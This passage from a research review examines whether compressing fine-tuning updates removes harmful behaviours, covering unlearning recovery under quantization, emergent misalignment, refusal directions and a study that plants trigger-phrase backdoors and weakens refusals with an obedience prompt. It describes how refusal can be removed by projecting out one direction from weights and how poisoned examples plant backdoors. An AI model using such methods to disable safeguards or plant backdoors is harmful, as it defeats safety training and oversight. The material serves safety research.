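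A given behaviour may need a different scale in different models. David and colleagues tried three datasets on seven base models. Tagging financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of the models, but maths needed fewer than tagging on the seventh. A backdoor could likewise disappear before a skill in one model and after it in another.

### Unlearning as the mirror case

An unlearning update suppresses material instead of adding it, so returning the model towards its earlier state brings that material back. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results this way, having found that models recovered forgotten text when their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

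The quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step, which is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change is lost. At 8 bits, 30 rounds to about 29.7 and 33 to about 32.8, so the change survives almost exactly. If most weights behave like this one at 4 bits, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

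For a few weights, rounding enlarges the change instead. If the weight had moved from 36 to 39, it would have crossed the boundary at 37.5, and its rounded value would have jumped from 25 to 50. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3 has a 12% chance of crossing one, and each crossing produces a change of 25, so the average change is still 3. Whole-model rounding therefore resembles DARE more than a uniform shrink, because most changes vanish and a few become much larger. An update might survive this when averaged over enough weights, but with the average change and rounding step that Mishra and Mehreen measured, only about one weight in 9,000 would move at all.

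One unlearning method cut a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word from 99.8 to 13.0, below the 14.3 of a model trained without them. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 when rounded to 4 bits, so the unlearned model recovered to 89% of the original's score at the same precision. GPTQ and AWQ, which both use calibration data, gave much the same results as simple rounding in tests on news articles.

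The news results also show whether compression weakens all of the update's effects at the same rate. Unlearning removed knowledge of the chosen articles, but it also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Comparing the unlearned model with the original, first at full precision and then with both at 4 bits, gives the retention of each effect.

| Unlearning method | Retention of forgetting | Retention of collateral damage |
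|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Preference training, with training on text to keep | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Preference training, with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the text it should forget, and preference training treats that text as a rejected answer. The wanted and unwanted effects of each update almost disappeared together, as the view predicts. Slightly more of the forgetting survived than of the unwanted effects in every row, but a one-point change in a test score moves these figures by 0.03 to 0.06.

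BitDelta's scale adapts to the size of the update, so compressing only the unlearning update would keep about 64% of its strength if its entries are Gaussian and the scales are untuned. Forgetting that needs less than 64% of the update's strength should therefore survive. *NeurStore* (2025), a system for storing models in databases, uses the same advantage. Differences between similar models usually span a smaller range than the weights themselves, so quantizing the differences loses less accuracy.

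Whole-model quantizers can also take the update into account. *DAQ* (2026) notes that minimising the squared error of the weights is the same as minimising the squared error of the update, and that doing so can degrade what the model learned after pretraining. It proposes choosing the quantizer's scale by how many weight changes keep their sign, or by how closely the quantized update matches the original in direction.

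### What later work on unlearning changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that recovery depends heavily on the unlearning method and on the measure. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) examined roughly 400 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about fictional authors. It excluded versions that had lost too much general usefulness or had not forgotten the facts, and scored each measure of remaining knowledge from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that 4-bit rounding did not raise it. Overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten ones scored 0.93, so the models seldom began to repeat the lost facts after rounding. The probability the models gave the forgotten answers scored only 0.60, and tests of whether a model had seen particular examples scored between 0.48 and 0.61. A partial return could raise the probability of a forgotten answer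 without making it the most likely one, which would explain the difference.

Text-based scores can move the other way. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding lowered the measures of extractable and overlapping text in many of 150 unlearned models.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, accept the rounding explanation, but the models they unlearned by full fine-tuning mostly do not show the effect. Several had barely forgotten anything, so there was little to recover. The most telling case is gradient ascent combined with training on text the model should retain, which reduced the score for word-for-word reproduction of the Harry Potter books to zero. The score stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen it rise from 0 to 17.9 with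 the same kind of method.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns training errors into weight changes, also affects how well unlearning survives compression. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several optimizers with the same unlearning objective. Adam, the usual choice, and a version of it that uses only the sign of each change produced about the same amount of forgetting at full precision, but the forgetting from the sign-based version held up better at 4 bits. Methods that estimate the direction of change without computing gradients produced less forgetting before rounding, but that forgetting survived rounding best.

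In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space where the forgetting works, and that rounding errors push it out of that region. On this account, compression undoes the forgetting because the model is sensitive to noise, not because small changes are lost. Adding random noise as large as the rounding error to an unlearned model could help separate the two explanations. If the noise also undid the forgetting, that would support Wang and colleagues, because random noise does not point back towards the original weights. The near-complete reversal of the collateral damage in the table above fits the loss of small changes better, though both could contribute.

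Wang and colleagues also report a much lower average recovery on news articles, with unlearned models going from 13% of the original model's knowledge to 54%. Those percentages match Zhang and colleagues' scores for word-for-word recall, averaged over the four methods in the table and divided by the original model's score at full precision. Dividing by the original model's score at 4 bits instead changes 54% to 92%, so the lower figure is not evidence that less of the forgetting was undone.

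Researchers have also found ways to make forgetting survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raise the learning rate and train only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With one preference-training method, this reduced word-for-word recall of the books at 4 bits from 66.0 to zero, but the score on knowledge the model should keep fell from 53.2 to 43.2. Abitante and colleagues train the forgetting into an adapter at a high learning rate and merge it before rounding. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on about 0.1% of the weights during training. For gradient ascent with a penalty, their full method lowered the score for knowledge of news articles after rounding from 50.9 to 33.0, compared with 27.1 before rounding. The methods in *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) were not designed around rounding, but their forgetting largely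 survived at 4 bits.

These results suggest that recovery depends on the unlearning update and is not an inevitable effect of low precision. Small updates are the most likely to be undone, and low precision might also weaken a model's refusals if safety training changed its weights only slightly.

### What the view cannot explain by itself

If every behaviour faded when the update shrank to the same scale, no compression rate would remove a backdoor and spare a skill from the same update. A return towards the base can therefore explain why harmful behaviours would disappear first only if there is a separate reason why they should require a larger share of the update than useful ones.

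One possible reason is the amount of training. David and colleagues found that training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate an adapter needed but hardly changed what it gained. Longer training may push an update further than the behaviour requires, so that it can shrink more before the behaviour fails. If so, a backdoor trained for a long time would survive more compression than one that was only just learned.

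The order in which compression removes behaviours could also depend on the base model. A shift that enables jailbreaks has to overcome the base's existing refusals, whereas a maths fine-tune may mostly bring out abilities the base nearly has. The jailbreak shift would then need more of the update to survive, so compression would remove it first. If the base had weak refusals and poor maths, compression would tend to remove the maths gains first.

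Scoring can make identical underlying changes look different. Attack success rate depends on a cut-off, so whether the harmful behaviour seems to disappear first depends partly on which side of that cut-off the shrunken update falls.

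## The argument that harmful behaviours are cheap to encode

According to the third view, two behaviours in the same update might tolerate different amounts of shrinking or rounding because one may take far fewer bits to state than the other. A backdoor can be a single instruction, such as "comply when this phrase appears", whereas knowing a company's product range means knowing thousands of separate details. If coarse storage destroys detail first, the backdoor should be among the last things lost.

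### Stating a rule and stating the exceptions

The minimum description length principle treats learning as compression. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe its most direct form, the two-part code. A sender wants to transmit a set of labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. For a language model, the inputs are prompts and the labels are the responses in the training data. She sends a model first, then the labels, coded with the help of that model's predictions:

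total length = L(θ) − log₂ Q(y | x)

Here L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the model θ, and Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the labels y given the inputs x. Encoding a response takes one bit if its probability is one half, and about 20 bits if its probability is one in a million. The sender picks the model with the smallest total, so adding a rule is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe. When the sender and receiver already have the base model, the first part of the message has to describe only the update.

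Suppose an attacker slips 100 poisoned examples into a training set. Each contains the same trigger, followed by a reply to which the base model gives a probability of about one in a million. Without a rule linking the trigger to the reply, each reply takes 20 bits to encode, or 2,000 bits in total. The rule takes 300 bits and reduces the encoding of each reply to almost nothing, so it shortens the total encoding if there are more than 15 examples.

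Suppose the poisoned examples were replaced with random access codes for 100 fictitious users, each drawn from about a million possible codes. No rule covers the codes, so each has to be stated separately. Stating one takes at least 20 bits and saves 20 bits, so stating all 100 takes at least 2,000 bits and yields no net saving. Fine-tuning may store them anyway, because training lowers the prediction loss without penalizing the bits used in the weights.

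The backdoor is therefore rare but has a short description. The calculation does not depend on the number of clean examples, so encoding the rule shortens the total description whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion. This is consistent with the finding of Souly, Rando and colleagues that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the training set, although they did not measure description length.

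Add a skill that takes 5,000 bits to state and saves 2 bits on each of 10,000 clean examples.

| Content of the update | Bits to state it | Bits saved on the training data | Saved per bit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | 300 | 2,000 | 6.7 |
| Skill | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| 100 unrelated codes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

With a budget of 1,000 bits, an ideal coder would keep the trigger rule and 35 of the codes, because the skill would not fit. The backdoor would have a retention of 1 and the skill a retention of 0, the reverse of preferential loss. However, with a budget between 5,000 and 5,299 bits, the coder would have room for the skill or the rule but not both, and it would keep the skill, which saves ten times as much. If the skill could be split into parts, some of it might also survive at much lower budgets.

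A rule's value still depends on how often it applies. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much a model has learned from its training data that also helps on new data. Random labels score close to zero, since memorising them helps with nothing else, and structure that applies only to rare inputs adds proportionally little to average performance. A coder that selected what to keep by average performance would therefore still tend to drop a rare backdoor. Description length adds to the water-filling account the number of bits needed to encode each behaviour, and a behaviour that needs few bits may survive even if its average value is low.

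This argument assumes an encoder that can identify the rules and describe each one separately. BitDelta instead stores a sign for every entry in the weight update, regardless of what rules the entries jointly encode. The argument is incomplete without a reason why a behaviour with a short description should also survive coarse approximation of the weights.

### Why a short description might tolerate rough weights

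Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to extend the two-part code to them. Their code gives each solution a length that depends on how much of the space of possible weights produces nearly the same predictions:

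length = log₂(total volume / volume within tolerance ε)

If many settings work, the sender doesn't need to specify any of them precisely. A solution that fills a thousandth of the space takes about 10 bits to describe, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20.

As the tolerance ε tightens, the acceptable volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, therefore determines how many more bits a given gain in accuracy requires. For example, if a model has two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and cutting the tolerance to a quarter requires two more bits. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½ and the same cut requires one more bit.

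A conventional statistical model with d independent parameters has λ = d/2. In a neural network λ can be much smaller, because many combinations of weights barely matter. Urdshals and colleagues proved that, if the model can represent the true source of the data, a two-part code exists whose excess length over the ideal code for n data points is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where m, the multiplicity, is a second number that describes the shape of the acceptable region. For large n, almost all of the excess comes from λ.

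They then tested whether λ predicts how well real models withstand compression. They used Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded all the weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss had risen by 0.5. They estimated λ separately by sampling random weight settings near the trained ones and measuring how much worse they performed on average. Checkpoints with a larger λ needed more permitted values, and over a large part of training this relationship was linear (R² = 0.98).

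The fit is impressive, but later checkpoints had a higher λ and also required more precision, so the two could rise together for a reason other than the one in the theory. The informal theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of permitted values. Over a short range, the two relationships would be hard to tell apart. Urdshals and colleagues add that their estimates of λ depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

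The two-weight example shows a weakness in the step from volume to rounding. If the loss depends only on w₁, the strip has far more room than the disc, but nearly all of that room lies along w₂. A quantizer that uses one step size for both weights must still round w₁ about as finely as before. The shorter description saves storage only if the quantizer gives w₂ fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues present this step as a less formal argument than their theorem, and they compare volumes instead of checking that the rounded weights stay inside the acceptable region.

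For a backdoor, the relevant volume is the set of updates that keep the trigger working, and for a skill it is the set that preserves the skill. The Pythia tests do not compare such sets, since they cover whole models and average loss on ordinary text. The theory gives a reason to expect that a behaviour will survive rounding if many different updates can produce it, but it does not establish that many different updates can produce harmful behaviours.

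### Broad harm is easier to learn than narrow harm

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one domain makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated messages, such as "I am bored".

Learning to write insecure code does not logically require a model to change its behaviour outside coding, so the spread of misbehaviour to other domains needs an explanation. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a general solution, in which the model misbehaves across domains, with a narrow one that confines the misbehaviour to the training domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach by their measures of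 efficiency and stability. A natural interpretation is that the general solution is easier to reach because it has a shorter description. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice when the subject is finance, and otherwise behave normally".

In the same study, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also searched for less damaging solutions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. The largest such difference in behaviour shrank as they added test questions, and they found no clear case of a narrower solution. This is only modest support for the idea that training favours the broad rule, because changing the learning-rate schedule explores a small part of the possible solutions.

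The result suggests that a general tendency to cause harm might take few bits to encode and be robust, and so might survive compression that removes a detailed skill. But by the same reasoning, harm confined to one domain takes more bits to encode and is more fragile than general harm. A backdoor is confined in this way, because the model must behave badly when the trigger is present and well when it is absent, and encoding that condition takes extra bits.

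If compression damaged the condition that triggers the harmful behaviour before the behaviour itself, the backdoor could fail in two ways. The trigger might stop working, which would make the model safer, or the harmful behaviour might begin to appear without the trigger, which would make the model more dangerous. Detecting the second failure would require testing the same requests without the trigger, because an attack success rate measured only on triggered prompts would miss it.

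*An Emergent Mirage*, published by Rao, Gong and colleagues in July 2026, questions how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using 6,000 pairs of answers to the same questions. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, even with a single rank-1 adapter, which consists of one pair of vectors. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist a second round of bad training. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, further bad training made the recovered model misaligned again.

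Rao and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent rapid recovery came from response length. They also failed to reproduce an earlier report that the adapter's weights change direction sharply when misalignment appears. They did not compare narrow solutions with general ones, so their results do not contradict those of Soligo and colleagues. But the results suggest caution about what the easy-to-encode rule is. A model may have learned partly from length or style, and an update that is easy to encode for that reason is weak evidence about harm itself.

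Emergent misalignment also differs from a change that makes a model easier to jailbreak. Rao and colleagues tested their models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models answered innocent questions harmfully without becoming much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Evidence that emergent misalignment takes little information to encode therefore does not show that the same is true of weakening refusals.

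### Refusal and its directions

For refusals, there is more direct evidence. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, mediates refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, use a version of the method. They average a model's activations over 32 prompts that it should refuse and over 32 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. Removing the component of each activation x that lies along r,

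x′ = x − (x · r) r

suppresses refusals. Adding a multiple of r instead makes the model refuse more often, including when a request is harmless.

The same removal can go into the weights. If W is a matrix whose output feeds into those activations, removing r from its output changes W to

W − r(rᵀW)

This is a rank-one update. Its description can be even shorter because the base model already determines almost everything in it. A receiver who has the base model could recompute r from 64 prompts and a line of instructions.

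One-bit coding would nonetheless shrink this update more than an ordinary one. Each entry is the product of a number from r and a number from rᵀW. If both sets of numbers are roughly Gaussian, the update keeps (2/π)², or about 0.41, of its strength, compared with 0.64 for an update whose entries are themselves Gaussian. The most compact way to disable refusals is thus no more likely to survive BitDelta than a skill is, unless it still works at less than half strength. A code that kept only the strongest singular direction, by contrast, would reproduce the update exactly.

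Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction, but it still takes little information to encode. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for recognising a request as harmful and for refusing it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Five directions take slightly more information to specify than one, but they are still a tiny part of a model with thousands of dimensions in each layer.

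Joad and colleagues studied refusals of unsafe requests and of requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. They calculated a refusal direction for each of 11 categories. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

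Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more widely. A single rank-one change may therefore be enough to weaken refusals in general, even though the model represents them in several ways.

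These experiments edit activations, and a fine-tune that weakens refusals may work through a different mechanism. Compact encoding also isn't unique to harmful behaviours. Removing the direction disables refusals and adding it strengthens them, so an update that teaches a model to refuse could be just as short as one that teaches it to comply.

### Useful behaviour can be just as cheap

Under the third view, harmful behaviours will outlast skills only if the skills take more bits to encode. Adapters have ample room for both. Tan, Du and Feng estimate that each trainable parameter can store 2 to 3.4 bits, so a 300-bit backdoor would take up the capacity of about 90 to 150 parameters. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter covering all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and could hold some 80 million bits.

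Capacity also depends on where the adapter's parameters are. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter when placed in the layers that process each token separately and 2.03 when placed in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Full fine-tuning of the same small model stored 3.95. These figures measure capacity, not how much a useful skill needs.

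A skill can need remarkably little. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which reduces an adapter to a handful of numbers. For each weight matrix, it takes a few of the strongest singular directions from the base model and leaves them fixed. It then adds a change of the form

UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the base and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

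Training 13 such numbers, stored at 16 bits each, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The trained part of the update takes up 208 bits, less than the trigger rule in the example above. Training 120 numbers raised the score to 95%. On a set of harder maths tests, an update of 196 numbers kept 87% of the average gain from full fine-tuning.

The size of the GSM8K gain depends on which score is used for the untrained model. In a second set of results, Morris and colleagues use an earlier paper's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, and the 13-number update reaches 91.8%. Some of the larger gain may reflect the prompt or the format of the answers. The method also worked less well on Llama models, which barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

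The small updates depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, an update of 13 numbers raised the score only from 76% to 83%, and one of 120 numbers raised it to 84%. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of information in the training signal. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, whereas imitating a written solution requires the model to fit every word, including words that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

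Tan and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained adapters on three-digit addition. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both raised accuracy from 77% to at least about 94%. The supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement learning adapters stored about 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, but they exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general.

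Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Donoway and colleagues distinguish more generally between fine-tuning that elicits an ability the base model already has, which may take very little information, and fine-tuning that teaches a new one, which takes more. Useful and harmful abilities can each be of either kind.

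This suggests a better version of the third view, in which behaviours close to what the base can already do take few bits to encode and behaviours that depend on new, unpredictable content take many. Weakening refusals probably takes few bits, because the base can already produce the answers. A backdoor that makes the model output a long random password would take many, even though it is just as narrow as a backdoor that disables refusals. If the same update also improved maths that the base could nearly do, an ideal coder might drop the password before the maths. If the update taught the details of an unfamiliar programming language and weakened refusals, the coder would probably drop the language first.

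### Does more content require a higher rate?

David, Caillon and Allauzen ran the closest test of whether an update's content determines the rate it needs. In one experiment, they trained adapters on between 2,000 and 32,000 different maths questions for the same number of steps, so questions in the smaller sets were repeated more often. R*(0.90), the lowest rate that keeps 90% of an adapter's improvement, rose with the number of different questions.

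The questions came from MetaMathQA, a collection that rewrites a smaller set of source problems in many ways. In a second experiment, David and colleagues kept the number of questions at 8,000 but drew them from more source problems. The required rate again tended to rise. Description length predicts this, because a new problem adds more information to the update than another variation on the same problem, which repeats much of the same content. A hundred poisoned examples with one trigger and one response are like the variations, since they also share much of their content.

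David and colleagues found similar evidence in the base model. They calculated how each example would change the weights at the start of training, and measured how large and how varied these changes were. More varied changes went with a higher required rate, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 24 sets of adapters on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. But on new sets of data and models, the correlations were −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1. Similarly, ranking by the number of different examples gave the correct order of required rates within one dataset but could reverse it between datasets.

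David and colleagues ran the most direct test, using data whose information content they controlled. They invented category-item pairs and gave each pair one of 16 labels. Choosing one of 16 labels at random takes 4 bits. They taught the model 128 of the 192 pairs and varied only the rule that produced the labels. At one extreme, a single random choice determined all the labels, for a total of 4 bits. At the other, each of the 128 labels was an independent random choice, for a total of 512 bits. The first case resembles a trigger rule, and the second resembles a list of unrelated access codes.

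To check these figures, they estimated the information with a prequential code, which sends the labels one after another. The sender codes each label, or each block of labels, using the predictions of a model trained on everything sent so far. The receiver trains an identical model as the labels arrive, so the sender doesn't have to transmit any weights. The estimates for sources of 4, 64, 128, 256 and 512 bits were in the correct order and were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values.

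Compressed adapters trained on labels from a shorter source did not reliably need a lower rate. This is strong evidence against the third view as a prediction about existing compression methods, because the experiment varied the property that is supposed to matter and kept the form of the task the same.

At 0.4 bits per value, an adapter with 40 million values takes 16 million bits, more than 30,000 times the largest source in the test. A 508-bit difference in content is negligible at that scale, which helps to explain the result. The compressed file is far from the shortest description of what the adapter learned, and its minimum size depends on how training spread the behaviour across the weights and how strongly it encoded the behaviour there.

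Other simple predictors did poorly too. Across the 24 sets of adapters on Mistral-7B, the required rate had a correlation of only 0.25 with how poorly the base model predicted the training text, and of −0.31 with how much fine-tuning improved its predictions. David and colleagues also compared 46 candidate measures on four base models. The best one used an ordinary file compressor to measure how much the training examples repeat one another. This result fits the idea that shared content takes fewer bits to encode, but the measure gives each dataset only one value, so it cannot explain why the same datasets change order from one base model to another.

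## Do harmful fine-tunes survive one-bit coding?

The most direct test is *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (November 2024). Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on harmful data and compressed the updates with BitDelta. One-bit coding almost eliminated a backdoor in two Llama 2 models but left a Mistral model's backdoor nearly intact. All four models are old, and no one seems to have published a replication on newer ones.

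### Four chat models and three attacks

Liu and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload and stores a compressed copy of each update. An attacker chooses the data but does not run the training. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Every update came from full fine-tuning, with the original chat model as the base rather than a raw pretrained one. For comparison, they also compressed the whole fine-tuned models, once by rounding the weights to 8-bit integers (int8) and once with GPTQ.

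One attack weakened refusals in general, with either the 100 harmful demonstrations or the ten harmless instructions under the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" prompt.

Another attack planted a harmful backdoor. The training data paired 100 harmful requests ending in a trigger of three nonsense words with compliant answers, and 100 harmful requests without the trigger with safe answers. The test used 100 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger. A harmfulness score of 3 or more out of 5 counted as a success, whereas the refusal tests required a score above 3.

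The last attack planted a targeted backdoor that was harmless in itself. Half of the 200 everyday instructions ended in a trigger, and the answers to those began with a fixed sentence about a watermark. The attack counted as successful only if the model began its answer with exactly that sentence.

### Backdoors before and after coding

The table gives attack success rates for the harmful backdoor after five epochs, or passes through the training data.

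| Model | Trigger, uncompressed | Trigger, int8 | Trigger, GPTQ | Trigger, one-bit update | No trigger, uncompressed | No trigger, one-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 47% | 47% | 49% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b | 65% | 65% | 66% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7b | 76% | 75% | 77% | 16% | 84% | 20% |
| Mistral-7b | 66% | 65% | 66% | 64% | 53% | 44% |

On the Llama models, this result does not depend on where the judge's cut-off lies. The 7-billion-parameter model's average harmfulness score fell from 2.87 to 1.02, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Liu and colleagues call this a 64% improvement, which understates the change, because even perfectly safe answers would have scored 1.

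Whole-model compression changed the triggered rates by no more than two points. GPTQ did not disable the backdoors, though its rounding errors could in theory have done so. Later work on newer models found similar results. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data, and 8-bit quantization did not weaken it in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) pruned 30% of the weights of models with backdoored adapters. Average attack success went from 77% to 80% on Llama-3-8B, from 74% to 75% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78% to 76% on Mistral-7B. Backdoors are therefore much harder to remove by whole-model compression than the unlearning updates that 4-bit rounding erased.

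Longer training strengthened the backdoor in the uncompressed Llama models but not in the compressed ones. On Llama-2-7b, attack success with the trigger was 5% after one epoch, 21% after two and 47% after five. One-bit coding reduced it to zero each time. David and colleagues found that longer training lets an adapter survive coarser coding, but five epochs were not enough to produce that effect here.

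The targeted backdoor followed a similar pattern. After the longest training, coding cut the rate at which the trigger produced the fixed sentence from 95% to 9% on Llama-2-7b, from 62% to 13% on Llama-2-13b and from 32% to 0% on Qwen. On Mistral the rate fell from 83% to 34%.

### Weakened refusals

The next table shows the attacks that weakened refusals without a trigger. Liu and colleagues tested each model under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and under the prompt that demands absolute obedience. Each arrow points from the uncompressed fine-tune to the one-bit version.

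| Model | Test prompt | Base | 100 harmful examples | Ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Ordinary | 0% | 24% → 2% | 13% → 0% |
| Llama-2-7b | Obedience | 0% | 27% → 3% | 22% → 0% |
| Llama-2-13b | Ordinary | 0% | 26% → 7% | 17% → 3% |
| Llama-2-13b | Obedience | 0% | 27% → 14% | 29% → 2% |
| Mistral-7b | Ordinary | 37% | 93% → 69% | 45% → 34% |
| Mistral-7b | Obedience | 60% | 95% → 33% | 48% → 39% |
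| Qwen2-7b | Ordinary | 27% | 24% → 25% | 22% → 22% |
| Qwen2-7b | Obedience | 9% | 16% → 3% | 14% → 16% |

Coding reduced the harm in all eight comparisons on the Llama models, but it removed the harmful backdoor more completely. With the obedience prompt, Llama-2-13b kept about half of the increase in harm from the 100 harmful examples. On Qwen, most of the fine-tunes had little effect on refusals, so coding had little to undo.

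Some of these rates conflict with the harmfulness scores published beside them. For Llama-2-7b with 100 harmful examples and the obedience prompt, 27% of responses are listed as scoring above 3. The average could then be at most 3.54, with all of those responses scoring 5 and the rest scoring 3, but it is listed as 3.86. For Mistral under the same conditions, the one-bit version has a lower success rate than the base (33% against 60%) but a higher average score (4.18 against 3.29). In each case, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, or the definition of success differed from the stated one. Both measures fell sharply on the Llama models, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the exact rates deserve little weight. The harmful-backdoor results pass the same check.

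### How much of a useful change survived?

To measure usefulness, Liu and colleagues tested the same fine-tunes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and limited each answer to 32 tokens. They call the loss of accuracy from coding bearable because it was under 10% on most models. On Llama-2-7b with the harmful backdoor, for example, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 59.2%, a relative drop of 8%.

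That comparison overstates how much of the fine-tuning's effect survives compression, because the chat model could already answer 48.2% of the questions before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues do not report retention, so the last two columns below were calculated for this report from their results. The backdoor figures assume that the original Llama models would have refused triggered requests, as they refused all the untriggered ones.

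| Model and fine-tuning data | TriviaQA, base | Uncompressed | One bit | Retention of TriviaQA gain | Retention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, harmful backdoor | 48.2% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.68 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13b, harmful backdoor | 54.3% | 68.3% | 59.4% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b, 100 harmful examples | 48.2% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.08 |

On Llama-2-7b, about 68% of the accuracy gain survived one-bit coding, while the backdoor disappeared. On Llama-2-13b, about 36% of the gain survived. Training length is unlikely to affect this comparison much, because one-bit coding left the triggered attack rate at 1% or less on both models after one, two and five epochs. Taken at face value, these results show that coding removed more of the backdoor than of the accuracy gain on both models.

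However, the useful change may not have been a skill. The backdoor's training data was 200 harmful requests with compliant or safe answers, which are very unlikely to have taught the model trivia. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b on 2,000 everyday instructions raised its trivia accuracy nearly as much as the backdoor training did, to 63.9%. Three epochs of training on TriviaQA raised it only to 55.7%. If the gains came from knowledge, training on trivia questions should have raised accuracy the most.

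A change in the form of the answers fits these figures better. Chat models often start with a preamble, so a wordy model may reach the 32-token limit before it answers. Almost any fine-tuning that made the model more direct would then raise its score. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the harmful examples were simple and contained no unfamiliar facts, so they did not encourage the model to make things up. That could explain why accuracy did not fall, but not why it rose by 16 points.

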